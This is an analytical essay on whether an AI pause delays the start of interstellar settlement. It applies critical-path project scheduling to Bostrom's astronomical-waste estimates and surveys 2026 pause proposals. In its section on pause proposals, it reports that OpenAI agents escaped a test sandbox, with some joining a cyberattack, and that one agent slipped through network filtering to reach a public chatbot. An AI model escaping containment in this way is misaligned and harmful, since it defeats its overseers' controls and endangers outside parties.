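# Does slowing AI development delay the start of cosmic expansion?

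## The assumption that later AI means later settlement

Cosmic expansion, as futurists use the phrase, is the spread of a civilisation from its home planet to other stars and eventually to other galaxies. Astronomers use the same phrase for the stretching of space itself, which matters here because it slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach. Nobody has begun to settle other stars, and nobody knows whether anyone will. Philosophers have still tried to estimate what doing so would be worth, and because their estimates tend to be enormous, people now cite them in the current debate about whether to slow the development of artificial intelligence.

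Advanced AI would probably speed up most kinds of engineering, including the kinds that interstellar travel depends on. An *AI pause*, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown, of any length or scope, in the development of more capable AI, would therefore delay that engineering. Ships would leave later, and the stars' energy would go unused in the meantime. Someone who counts that as a loss has a reason to oppose a pause, apart from anything AI might do for people alive today.

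This reasoning usually assumes that delaying AI by a year delays settlement by a year. That may be true, but settlement could also be delayed by only a month, or not at all, if something other than AI limits how soon ships can launch.

### What Bostrom calculated

The argument goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It starts from the observation that stars are burning now and almost all of their energy dissipates unused. A sufficiently advanced civilisation could use that energy to support lives worth living. Energy that has already dissipated cannot support anyone, so for each year the stars stay unsettled, the lives they could have sustained that year are lost. Faster technological progress would bring settlement forward and reduce the loss.

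He then estimates its size. The Virgo Supercluster, the large grouping of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom borrows an estimate that one star, powering a planet-sized computer built with advanced molecular nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules), could supply 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain, on a typical estimate, performs 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and he assumes that simulating enough of the surroundings to give a mind ordinary-seeming experiences adds little to the bill. The number of simulated minds that could run at once is therefore

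10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each person lives for about a century, which the paper implies but doesn't state, then a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. Dividing by the roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Not everyone accepts that a simulated brain would have experiences, so he also gives a figure without simulated minds. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, slightly more than now live on Earth, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. The same division then gives a loss of over 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives per second, which is smaller than the first figure by a factor of 10¹⁶.

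Both estimates share further assumptions. The lives have to be good ones, which Bostrom thinks is a safe assumption for any civilisation able to settle a supercluster. Value has to add up, so that a life counts for no less because many others exist, and a life far in the future has to count as much as one now (he argues that both conditions can be relaxed a little without changing the result). He is fairly careful about the physics, and sets aside a much larger estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. He also counts only the Virgo Supercluster, a small part of what a civilisation might settle, because the larger the region, the more likely it is that someone else will have reached part of it first.

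### The step from technology to settlement

These figures measure the loss from delayed settlement. Bostrom applies them to technology on an explicit condition. An advance in technology is worth 10²⁹ lives if it "leads to colonization" of the supercluster one second earlier than would otherwise have happened. He does not show that any particular advance would bring settlement forward by any amount. A cheaper rocket, a better battery and a more capable AI model are all advances in technology, and there is no obvious reason why getting each of them a year sooner should bring settlement forward by a year.

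The full figure also applies only if the whole process of settlement runs one second earlier, through to the last star, because a supercluster takes time to fill. If later events cancel the head start, the gain is much smaller.

None of this damages Bostrom's paper, because it concludes that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades, so cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He reached this conclusion even though treating each year of technological delay as a full year's loss of stars strengthens the case for speed. The assumption that later AI means later settlement matters far more to someone who uses the same figures to argue against a pause.

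The *pass-through* is the share of a delay to AI that carries over to the start of expansion. If a pause sets AI back by ten years and expansion begins two years late as a result, the pass-through is 0.2. Anyone who multiplies the length of a pause by Bostrom's annual loss is assuming, usually without saying so, that the pass-through is 1, meaning the whole delay carries over.

This value has some support. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for instance, expects a vast population of superhuman AI systems to develop near-light-speed spacecraft within "a year or two" of starting to invent technology for themselves. If spacecraft follow AI after a short, fixed interval, delaying AI delays spacecraft by the same amount. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) splits Cotra's claim in two. The first part is that automating AI research would make AI systems much better very quickly.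 Epoch AI finds this quite plausible and has done empirical work on it. The second is that enough such systems could then build starships within a couple of years, which almost nobody has tried to check.

To check whether starships would come soon after advanced AI, researchers would have to choose a specific machine, make assumptions about the AI systems (how many there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control), and estimate how long those systems would take to develop it. When Epoch AI looked for public work of this kind in July 2026, it could think of one example, a study of solar power. So for now, the belief rests mostly on a general expectation about what very capable systems could do. Even if it is right, it is only about when somebody could build the ships, and nobody might send them until later.

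### Lost stars in the argument over a pause

Slowing AI is no longer a fringe proposal. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported that leading figures in the industry were calling for it in September 2026. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had written an essay warning of the technology's risks.

Well before that, campaigners for a pause had heard the objection that delay means losing stars. Holly Elmore, who left a job in animal welfare to work for a pause, describes in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* her confusion at hearing people worried about AI risk say that each day's wait for artificial general intelligence puts more galaxies permanently out of reach.

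A fuller version appears in *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay addressed to people who give great moral weight to the far future. The essay argues that interstellar settlement is unlikely, perhaps impossible, without advanced AI. If humanity never developed it, we might live on Earth for another 100,000 years and then be wiped out by an asteroid or a supervolcano, having realised about a billionth of our potential. The essay concludes that because pauses make this outcome more likely, anyone considering one should count the "astronomical opportunity cost" of going without AI.

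Never settling space would lose far more value than settling it late, and a pause that ends would lead only to late settlement. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that writers use the term for both losses, although Bostrom coined it for delay alone. On the entry's rough estimate, a decade's delay forfeits only about a billionth of the attainable value. An opponent of a pause can still appeal to the larger loss, but then has to argue that the pause would probably become permanent.

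Some of the more developed arguments on either side don't rely on cosmic expansion. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants faster AI development because of the medicine and prosperity it could bring people now alive. He thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. He also denies that Bostrom's case for safety applies to AI, because an asteroid might end the prospects of intelligent life from Earth, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity could still settle the galaxies. Leaving out the cosmic stakes greatly changes how much delay a reduction in risk can justify. Barnett would not accept a ten-year delay to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, while Bostrom would have accepted ten million years for the same reduction.

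In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith supports restraint but takes the downsides of waiting seriously. His simple model includes the deaths of existing people, at about 0.75% of the population per year, and the background risk of some other existential catastrophe, at about 0.1% per year. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, and he expects at least the first few years of delay to do so. The model does not count unused starlight as a loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues only from the interests of people who already exist and leaves the view that counts all possible future generations for later work.

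The argument from lost stars seems to be more common in online discussion than in the papers one might expect to rely on it. It still matters, because anyone who cares about future generations on Bostrom's terms has to count a later departure as some loss, and to estimate that loss they need to know how long the delay would be.

### Four events that could count as the start

They also need to know what "departure" means. At least four events could mark the start of cosmic expansion, and they might be decades or centuries apart.

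The least demanding starting point for cosmic expansion is the first probe to reach another star. The probe only has to arrive in working order, and it may just fly past and send back pictures. The two Voyager spacecraft have travelled beyond the planets, and nobody regards their launch in 1977 as the beginning of cosmic settlement. A probe that only visits a star captures none of the energy that Bostrom counted as lost.

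A self-sustaining settlement around another star is a much larger undertaking. It could consist of people or machines, but it must be able to survive if all supplies from the solar system stop, so it has to mine, manufacture and repair everything locally. Advice from home would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star. Such a settlement might thrive for ages without founding another.

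Expansion becomes self-sustaining with the first self-replicating wave. Writers on the subject usually have in mind the *self-replicating probe*, a spacecraft that can build copies of itself, and other machines, from material at its destination. It launches the copies towards further stars, where they do the same. The probes can then multiply without further help from Earth, and a small first shipment may in time reach a whole galaxy.

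The last event is a mass launch towards other galaxies. A civilisation sends a very large number of these probes directly from home instead of waiting for a wave to cross the Milky Way. The launch takes a great deal of energy, and a common proposal is to supply it with a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked through the physics of such a project, using a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for taking planets apart. By Epoch AI's account, they concluded that humanity could launch it within decades.

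The *start date* is when self-sustaining expansion beyond the solar system begins. This is normally the launch of the first self-replicating wave, but it could instead be the mass launch, since a civilisation with a Dyson swarm need not settle neighbouring stars before aiming further out. The mass launch may be the date that matters for the total matter and energy a civilisation can ever reach, because most of it is outside the Milky Way.

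A single pause in AI development could delay one of these dates without changing another. A small flyby probe might need little software beyond what already exists, in which case pausing work on more capable AI would not delay it. A self-replicating probe has to run a mine and a factory without human guidance, and *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* treats autonomous, intelligent agents as almost certainly necessary for managing such probes. Suppose that is right. Using invented dates, suppose also that the probes would be ready in 2070 without a pause and would leave at once, and that the Dyson swarm for a mass launch would take until 2150 to build and need no AI beyond what a pause would permit. A ten-year pause would then delay the self-replicating probes until 2080, but the mass launch would still go ahead in 2150.

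## How a delay to one prerequisite moves the start date

The mass launch keeps its date in that example because the Dyson swarm takes longer than anything else. Since the 1950s, planners of large projects have had a standard method for identifying which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late. The method works for any *prerequisite* of cosmic expansion, meaning anything that people or machines must finish before expansion can begin, such as a technology, an energy supply or an agreement.

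### The critical path method

In late 1956 the chemical company du Pont began looking into using computers to manage its engineering projects. Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, assigned James Kelley to help, and he worked with Morgan Walker of du Pont. They described their critical path method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959). The US Navy developed a very similar technique, PERT, at about the same time and used it on its Polaris missile programme. *Research Notes for Chapter 16* (Baker and Trietsch, 2019) treats the two as independent inventions.

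The planner first lists every job and notes which jobs must come before it. Builders, for instance, cannot pour concrete until they have built the forms that hold it. The planner then estimates how long each job will take. A job can start once all the jobs before it have finished, so its earliest start is the latest of their finishing times. Repeating this calculation from the beginning of the project to the end gives the earliest possible completion date. Working backwards from that date gives the latest time each job could finish without delaying the project.

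Many jobs have more time available than they need. A job's *slack* (Kelley and Walker call it float) is how long it can slip without moving the completion date. A job with no slack is critical, and a delay to it delays the whole project by the same amount. The critical jobs form at least one unbroken chain from beginning to end, called the critical path, which is the longest route through the project.

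*Sensitivity Analysis of Arc Criticalities in Stochastic Activity Networks* (Wan and Fu, 2020) uses a small example project with five tasks and three routes from start to finish. If the durations are in weeks, the routes take 12, 11 and 8 weeks, so the project takes 12. One ten-week task lies only on the 11-week route. It can run one week late without delaying the project, but if it runs three weeks late, the project finishes two weeks late.

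*Activity networks determine project performance* (2022) examined 323 schedules from 77 construction projects, with between 100 and 16,000 tasks each. The share of tasks on the critical path fell as the number of tasks grew. A randomly chosen task in a project as large as settling the stars would therefore probably have some slack. But this is weak evidence about AI, because AI isn't a random choice and people single it out because so much other work might depend on it.

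### Two chains and a pause

For the purposes of a pause, the whole project reduces to two chains. One contains advanced AI and the work that has to wait for it, and finishes in year X. The other contains the prerequisites whose dates would be the same with or without a pause, and the last of these finishes in year C. Expansion needs both chains, so without a pause

start date = max(X, C),

where "max" means the later of the two dates. A pause of d years moves the AI chain to X + d and leaves C where it was:

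start date after the pause = max(X + d, C).

The delay is the difference between these two dates. Whatever finishes last is the *binding prerequisite*, because it sets the start date.

Suppose X is 2080 and the pause lasts 20 years, so the AI chain finishes in 2100 instead. All dates here and below are illustrative, not forecasts.

In this example, the AI chain finishes in 2080 without the pause and in 2100 with it. If the independent prerequisite finishes in 2060, the pause delays the start of expansion by the full 20 years, from 2080 to 2100. If the prerequisite finishes in 2090, the AI chain has ten years of slack, so the pause delays the start by only ten years, from 2090 to 2100, for a pass-through of 0.5. If the prerequisite finishes in 2150, expansion starts in 2150 with or without the pause.

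When a d-year delay to one prerequisite moves the start date by the full d years, everything afterwards also happens d years late. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord models this idealised kind of delay as a shift of humanity's whole future.

The case where C is 2090 also shows that a pass-through measured for one pause may not hold for the next. A ten-year pause would not have delayed the start, but a second one straight afterwards would have delayed it by the full ten years, because the first had used up the slack. Other delays use up the same slack, so if a war or a shortage of computer chips had already set AI back by a decade, even the first pause would have delayed the start. Kelley and Walker make the same point about ordinary projects, where some jobs can slip without affecting any other job, while others delay everything that follows them.

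The formula also applies to speeding AI up. If C is 2150, getting AI sooner does not change the start date. If C is 2060, finishing the AI chain 30 years early makes expansion start only 20 years earlier, because the other prerequisite then finishes last. Wan and Fu similarly warn project managers that a critical task will probably stop being critical if they shorten it too much. The case for speeding up AI to start expansion sooner therefore depends on the AI chain finishing last, as does the case against a pause.

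It's also easy to leave things out of either chain, which could make the estimated pass-through too high or too low. An overlooked independent prerequisite can only make C later or leave it unchanged, so including it would lower the pass-through or leave it unchanged. Overlooked work that has to wait for AI makes X later, so including it would raise the pass-through or leave it unchanged.

### When the dates are uncertain

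Nobody knows X or C. Kelley and Walker saw that uncertain durations made it hard to define how critical a job is, and they left the problem open. One answer was simulation, in which a computer draws a random duration for every job, finds the critical path, and repeats the process many times. The share of runs in which a job is on the critical path estimates its *criticality index*, the probability that it will be critical. McShane (2026), in *Algorithm for identifying and Prioritizing non critical path delays*, traces the idea to work Van Slyke published in 1963 and notes that it exposed risky parts of a project that had looked safe on a fixed schedule.

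The expected delay from a short pause is the length of the pause multiplied by the probability that the AI chain finishes last.

To see why, take one possible pair of dates for X and C and lengthen the pause a day at a time. As long as the AI chain still finishes before C, an extra day of pause makes no difference. Once it finishes after C, each extra day delays the start by a day. Now average over all the possible pairs of dates. An extra day of pause delays the start, on average, by one day times the probability that the AI chain is last at that point. If p(s) is this probability after a pause of s years, then

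p(s) = P(X + s > C)

and adding up over the whole pause gives

expected delay = ∫₀ᵈ p(s) ds.

The expected delay is d times the average value of p during the pause. When the pause is too short to change p much, that average is close to p(0), so the expected delay is roughly d × p(0).

Economists use the same result in models of choice, where Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, state it as the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem. In their version, someone picks the best of several options whose values are partly random. Making one option slightly more valuable raises the expected value of the best option by that amount times the probability of choosing the improved one. For a pause, the options are the two chains, their values are finishing dates, and the "best" is the latest. (The theorem assumes that exact ties have no chance of happening.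 If they could happen, a tie would count as the AI chain finishing last, since any pause would then cause a delay.)

Suppose the probability that the AI chain finishes last rises steadily from 40% with no pause to 60% after a 20-year pause. The average is 50%, so the expected delay is 10 years. Splitting up the outcomes gives the same answer. There is a 40% chance that the AI chain would have finished last anyway, in which case the start moves by all 20 years. There is also a 40% chance that it doesn't finish last even after the pause, in which case the start doesn't move. In the remaining 20% of cases, the AI chain becomes last at some point during the pause, and the delay averages 10 years. Weighted by probability, these delays add up to 8 + 0 + 2 = 10 years. So although the expected delay is 10 years, the actual delay will most likely be either 20 years or none.

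A longer pause never makes the AI chain less likely to finish last, so each further year of pause adds at least as much expected delay as the year before. A long pause therefore tends to cause more delay per year of pause than a short one. The 40% and 60% above fit someone who thinks the independent prerequisite is equally likely to finish at any time from 40 years before the AI chain to 60 years after it. This person would expect a five-year pause to delay the start by about 2.1 years, or 43% of the pause's length. They would expect a 60-year pause to delay it by 42 years, or 70%, and each year of pause after the sixtieth to delay it by a full year.

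The probability rises faster when the gap between the two chains is easier to predict. In Wan and Fu's simulations, each task's duration had a standard deviation of only 2, and lengthening one task from an average of 10 to an average of 35 raised its probability of being critical from almost nothing to over 99%. Real projects are much less predictable. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) reports that in field data from ordinary projects, the standard deviation of a task's duration was typically about as large as its average. People have far less experience of building starships, so estimated durations alone probably can't justify a probability very close to 0 or 1.

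With this much uncertainty, putting best guesses into the formula can give badly wrong answers. Suppose that X is still 2080 and C is equally likely to be 2080 or 2120. A 20-year pause then has an even chance of causing a 20-year delay or none, so the expected delay is 10 years, but using the average value of C, 2100, gives a delay of zero. If C is instead equally likely to be 2040 or 2100, the expected delay is again 10 years, but using the average, 2070, gives a delay of 20 years. Trietsch and Baker describe a related error in project planning, where using average durations makes the expected completion date look too early. With a pause, the error can make the delay look either too short or too long, because the delay is the difference between two completion dates.

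The probability result holds even if X and C are statistically dependent, as long as pausing AI does not itself change C. For example, a long economic depression might make both of them later. A shared influence can still change the slack, though. If the two chains would take 50 and 70 years from now, the AI chain has 20 years of slack, and a 20-year pause does not delay the start. If everything goes twice as fast, the chains take 25 and 35 years, the slack is only 10 years, and the same pause delays the start by 10 years.

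### Prerequisites that wait for AI

So far C has stayed the same during a pause, but a pause could change it. Suppose the last prerequisite would finish in 2150 without a pause, but the work on it takes a century and cannot begin until advanced AI arrives in 2050. A 20-year pause moves the arrival of AI to 2070 and the end of the work to 2170. Expansion then starts 20 years late, whereas it would have started on time if the prerequisite had been due in 2150 regardless of when AI arrived.

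Tasks can run in parallel, at the same time, or in series, where one has to wait for another. According to Baker and Trietsch's *Research Notes*, durations in series add up, while in parallel only the longest counts. If AI arrives in year A and the remaining work then takes L years, expansion starts in year A + L. If a pause delays AI by d years and doesn't change L, expansion starts in year A + d + L. The start is therefore delayed by d years whether L is ten years or ten thousand, even if nobody can predict L.

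A pause of a few years in AI development can delay the start of cosmic expansion even if starships are centuries away. If all the work that fills those centuries has to wait for AI, each year of the pause delays the start by a year, just as it could if the path from AI to starships took only the year or two that Cotra expects. The size of the delay depends on how much of the work could go ahead without AI. We can infer very little about that from the total time the work takes, so a long timeline doesn't show that a pause is harmless.

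A pause that delays the AI chain by d years leaves the start date unchanged only if there is a second bottleneck that is independent of AI and finishes at least d years after the AI chain would have finished without the pause.

Most real projects mix tasks in series with tasks in parallel. Krivulin (1993), in *Unbiased Estimates for Gradients of Stochastic Network Performance Measures*, shows that the completion time of such a project can always be written using only addition and max, even when the durations are random. One of his examples has six tasks with durations τ₁ to τ₆, and its completion time is

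t = τ₁ + max(max(τ₂, τ₃) + τ₄, τ₃ + τ₅) + τ₆.

Tasks 1 and 6 are outside every max, so any delay to either one delays the start date by the same amount. Task 2 is inside two nested maxes, so a delay to it may not move the start date. For example, if task 3 takes 30 years and task 2 takes 10, task 2 can run 20 years late without moving the start date.

Advanced AI could occupy any of these positions. It is like task 1 if nothing else can begin without it, and more like task 2 if it is one of several inputs to a later stage. A pause would delay expansion by its full length only if AI is outside every max or AI's branch is the longest wherever it meets another.

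### Partial dependence

Many prerequisites are likely to fall between not needing AI at all and having to wait for it from the start. Some might need AI for only part of the work. Suppose engineers can prepare for a task without advanced AI until 2060, after which the remaining work takes 90 years and needs AI throughout. If AI arrives in 2050, ten years before it is needed, the task finishes in 2150. If a 20-year pause moves AI's arrival to 2070, the task finishes in 2160, ten years later.

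If the task needs AI only for its last five years, from 2145 onwards, the same pause causes no delay, even though nobody could finish the task without AI. The slack is therefore the time between the arrival of AI and the year the work first needs it. Measuring to the year the work ends would make the slack look much too large.

AI might instead speed up work that people could finish on their own. Suppose it multiplies the pace by k. During each year of a pause, people do one year's worth of work at the old pace, when with AI they would have done k years' worth. They fall behind by k − 1 years' worth of old-pace work, and once AI arrives it takes (k − 1)/k of a year to catch up. The pass-through is therefore

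1 − 1/k,

as long as the task is still unfinished when AI arrives and is the last to finish. The table applies this to four tasks that would all finish in 2150 if AI arrived in 2050, and shows what happens if a 20-year pause delays AI until 2070.

| AI multiplies the pace by | Work left in 2050, in years at the old pace | Finish after the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 100 | 2150 | 0 years |
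| 2 | 200 | 2160 | 10 years |
| 5 | 500 | 2166 | 16 years |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2168 | 18 years |

The pass-through therefore depends on how much AI would speed up work on the prerequisite. If AI increased the pace by 10%, the pass-through would be only about 0.09. If the increase were very large, the pass-through would be almost the same as if the work could not begin without AI, because people would have done only a tiny part of it beforehand. So someone who expects advanced AI to transform engineering has to expect most of a pause to pass through, even for tasks that humans could eventually finish unaided.

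A pause might also delay both chains at once. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2026), in *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups*, study tasks that run late together because they rely on the same supplier, team or platform. In one of their examples, the Boeing 787, shortages of shared parts, especially fasteners, slowed many assembly tasks at the same time and contributed to years of delay. They warn that treating such delays as unrelated can greatly understate how late a project might finish.

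In the earlier example, with X at 2080 and C at 2090, a 20-year pause delayed the start by only 10 years. That assumed the pause didn't affect C. If it also delays C by 15 years, to 2105, the start is delayed by 15 years.

With uncertain dates, a short pause has an expected pass-through of

p + (1 − p)q,

where p is the probability that the AI chain finishes last and q is the share of the pause that carries over to the other chain. *Pricing the Right to Renege in Search Markets* (2025), which is about the trucking market, contains a proof of the general rule for two options, one of them with a random payoff: the effect of a small change is its effect on each option, weighted by the probability that this option comes out on top. If p is 40% and a quarter of the pause carries over, the pass-through is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. A one-year pause would then delay expansion by between six and seven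 months on average, compared with a little under five if the other chain were independent.

A delay to one prerequisite can matter less when there is an alternative to it. Research projects often pursue several designs in parallel until one works, and Baker and Trietsch's *Research Notes* describe planning methods in which the next stage can begin as soon as the first of several tasks finishes. Its start then depends on the earliest finish date rather than the latest. If engineers could have self-replicating probes ready by 2080 with advanced AI or by 2095 without it, a 20-year pause in AI development would delay the probes by 15 years, and a longer pause would delay them no further. This limit exists only if engineers can build the probes without advanced AI, which may not be possible.

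People can also respond to a delay by working faster afterwards. Kelley and Walker give each job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a shorter "crash" duration, which is the shortest possible however much is spent. If the work that follows AI would have gone at its normal pace, a later generation could spend more to speed it up and recover some of the lost years, even if each task has to wait for the one before it. A civilisation that was already building as fast as it could would be unable to do this.

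## What a pause stops, what continues and what follows

A ten-year pause could delay advanced AI by more or less than ten years. Developers might make up some of the lost time afterwards, or they might struggle to restart and lose more. The start date of cosmic expansion depends on the *lasting delay*, meaning how much later AI reaches a given level of capability than it would have without the pause. The length of the pause affects this delay, but what people are allowed to keep doing during it matters at least as much.

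### From one company's halt to a worldwide treaty

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some of its training twice in 2026. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that in July, thousands of the company's AI agents broke out of a sandbox (a closed-off digital environment for testing) and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on another AI company. OpenAI responded by stopping part of its training for two weeks. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

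The second halt was broader. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running an existing model. The company set no end date and made resuming conditional on closing the gap and testing the system further. It resumed training and internal use of these models in early October, less than two weeks after the incident, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

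A halt to frontier training would apply to every developer, but only to new models that would be among the most advanced at the time. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter that asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill against new AI data centres, quotes the letter's request that governments impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. The labs did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

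In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI in the United States until a new federal agency was running and had written safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

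Casar said the superintelligence ban he proposed with Sanders would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. If so, the law could take away tools that engineers rely on now, as well as future ones.

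The broadest proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They want a treaty of unlimited duration that would impose a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes in his 2026 working paper that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

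| Pause | Use of existing models | Robotics | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September halt | Tool use stops for OpenAI's most capable models | Continues | Continue |
| Halt to training above GPT-4 | Continues | Continues, without new frontier models | Continue |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Continues, except for models with banned traits | Continues, within limits on the AI that controls the robots | Continue, with possible export controls |
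| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Depends on where the treaty draws the line for "advanced" | Continues, within the same line | Infrastructure for advanced AI stops |

None of these measures targets launch vehicles, solar power or industry in space. Companies could keep making rockets cheaper and improving robots' motors and hands even under the strictest one. But a self-replicating probe would still lack the software to run itself.

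A pause might slow this other work indirectly. Bostrom warns that one could cause a recession and a general loss of hope. Either could make it harder for rocket companies to find investors. But a pause could also speed the work up if money and engineers moved from AI to other industries.

### When only one developer stops

After OpenAI's first halt, Anthropic, one of its main rivals, said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The start date of cosmic expansion doesn't depend on which company reaches advanced AI first. If the leading developer is three months ahead and stops for a year, a rival that keeps working reaches the same point three months later than the leader would have. The lasting delay is therefore the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter.

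Bostrom puts current leads at a few months and says it is unclear who is ahead. He finds a pause by the frontrunner relatively attractive partly because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. OpenAI has complained about this chance for competitors to catch up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said its halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it wants all developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels of capability. If every developer accepted such rules, nobody would be left to overtake those who stopped, and much more of the delay from a pause would last.

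The same reasoning applies to a ban in one country, except that the relevant lead is the one that country's developers have over foreign developers, not one company's lead. Bostrom adds that the work may move to less cooperative states or continue in secret, so a national ban could cause little delay while putting the technology in worse hands. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause of some years may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country.

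### Chips that pile up during a pause

Developers may be able to make up lost time after a pause, even one that binds them all. If chip factories keep running, developers will resume with much more computing power than they had when they stopped. Bostrom calls this an overhang and lists it among the ways a pause could do harm. AI might then improve explosively, before society has had any experience with the weaker systems in between. Such a jump would be more dangerous than gradual progress, but it would also recover lost time and so delay cosmic expansion less.

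In a simple model where half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better algorithms, a ten-year pause that stops work on algorithms while chip production grows as before delays AI by five years. The other five years' worth of progress builds up as unused chips and is recovered when the pause ends. More generally, if *a* is the share of progress that comes from the work the pause stops, a pause of *P* years causes a lasting delay of about *aP* years.

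There is a limit to this, because AI cannot arrive while the pause is still on. If it would otherwise have arrived T years after the pause began, it will be at least P − T years late, however many chips are waiting. So

lasting delay = max(*a*P, P − T).

If *a* is one half and the pause lasts ten years, AI that was 20 years away arrives five years late, while AI that was three years away arrives seven years late. Catching up therefore shortens the delay most when the pause comes long before advanced AI would have arrived. If advanced AI is only a few years off, a long, effective pause should delay it by most of the pause's length.

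The chips would probably recover less than this. Companies buy AI chips largely to train and run models, so they would order fewer if nobody could train larger ones, though they would still need some to run existing models. Chips also can't fully replace research. Developers learn which methods work by trying them on large models, and a company that went straight to a training run a thousand times larger than any before it would probably hit many problems at once that gradual growth would have exposed one at a time.

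Governments might not allow such a leap either, because a government worried enough to impose a pause would probably insist on small steps afterwards. When OpenAI restarted in October, it tightened security and ran frontier training without internet access. The monitoring system it introduced after the first halt adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

A pause can also prevent the overhang by stopping hardware from accumulating. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would do this, and the data centre bill would do so partly, by prohibiting the construction of new AI data centres. These measures reduce the risk of a sudden leap, but they also remove much of the opportunity to make up lost time afterwards. If a treaty froze hardware and algorithms completely, *a* would be 1, and the full length of the pause would remain as delay.

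Nobody has measured *a* for a real pause. OpenAI's halts were much too short for computing power to build up. The company released a new model, Astra, on 3 September (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), about two weeks after announcing its first halt. But the model may have been nearly finished before the halt began, and nobody knows when it would have come out otherwise. A long halt to frontier training alone would probably cause a lasting delay somewhat shorter than the halt, but it is hard to estimate the delay more precisely.

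### Doing the safety work early

Part of a pause may replace waiting that would otherwise happen later. Suppose developers were going to stop for three years to make a superhuman system safe just before using it. If they did two years of that work during an earlier pause, they could cut the later stop to one year, and the system would come into use on the original date. The same is true if expansion has to wait for an agreement and diplomats use the pause to negotiate it.

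Bostrom's paper gives a reason to expect an early pause to shorten the later stop by less than the pause's own length. Before advanced systems exist, safety researchers must work with weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once an advanced system is available, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their work. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, then at roughly its pace before the system existed for several years, and slowly after that. If a year of early work achieves only what six months would achieve later, a two-year early pause takes one year off the later stop and leaves a lasting delay of one year.

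This saving also requires that someone would otherwise have paused later. If competition would have pushed developers to release the system as soon as it worked, there would be no later pause for an early one to replace. The early pause may still make the system safer, but its full length would add to the delay.

### When Bostrom thinks a pause is worth having

Bostrom uses these rates of progress to ask when a pause would do the most good. He counts only people already alive, who may die of age or disease while they wait.

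In his basic model, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 per year before superintelligence and at a rate *m*₁ of 1/1,400 per year after a successful launch. The launch itself might kill everyone. The probability of this is *p*₀ today, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

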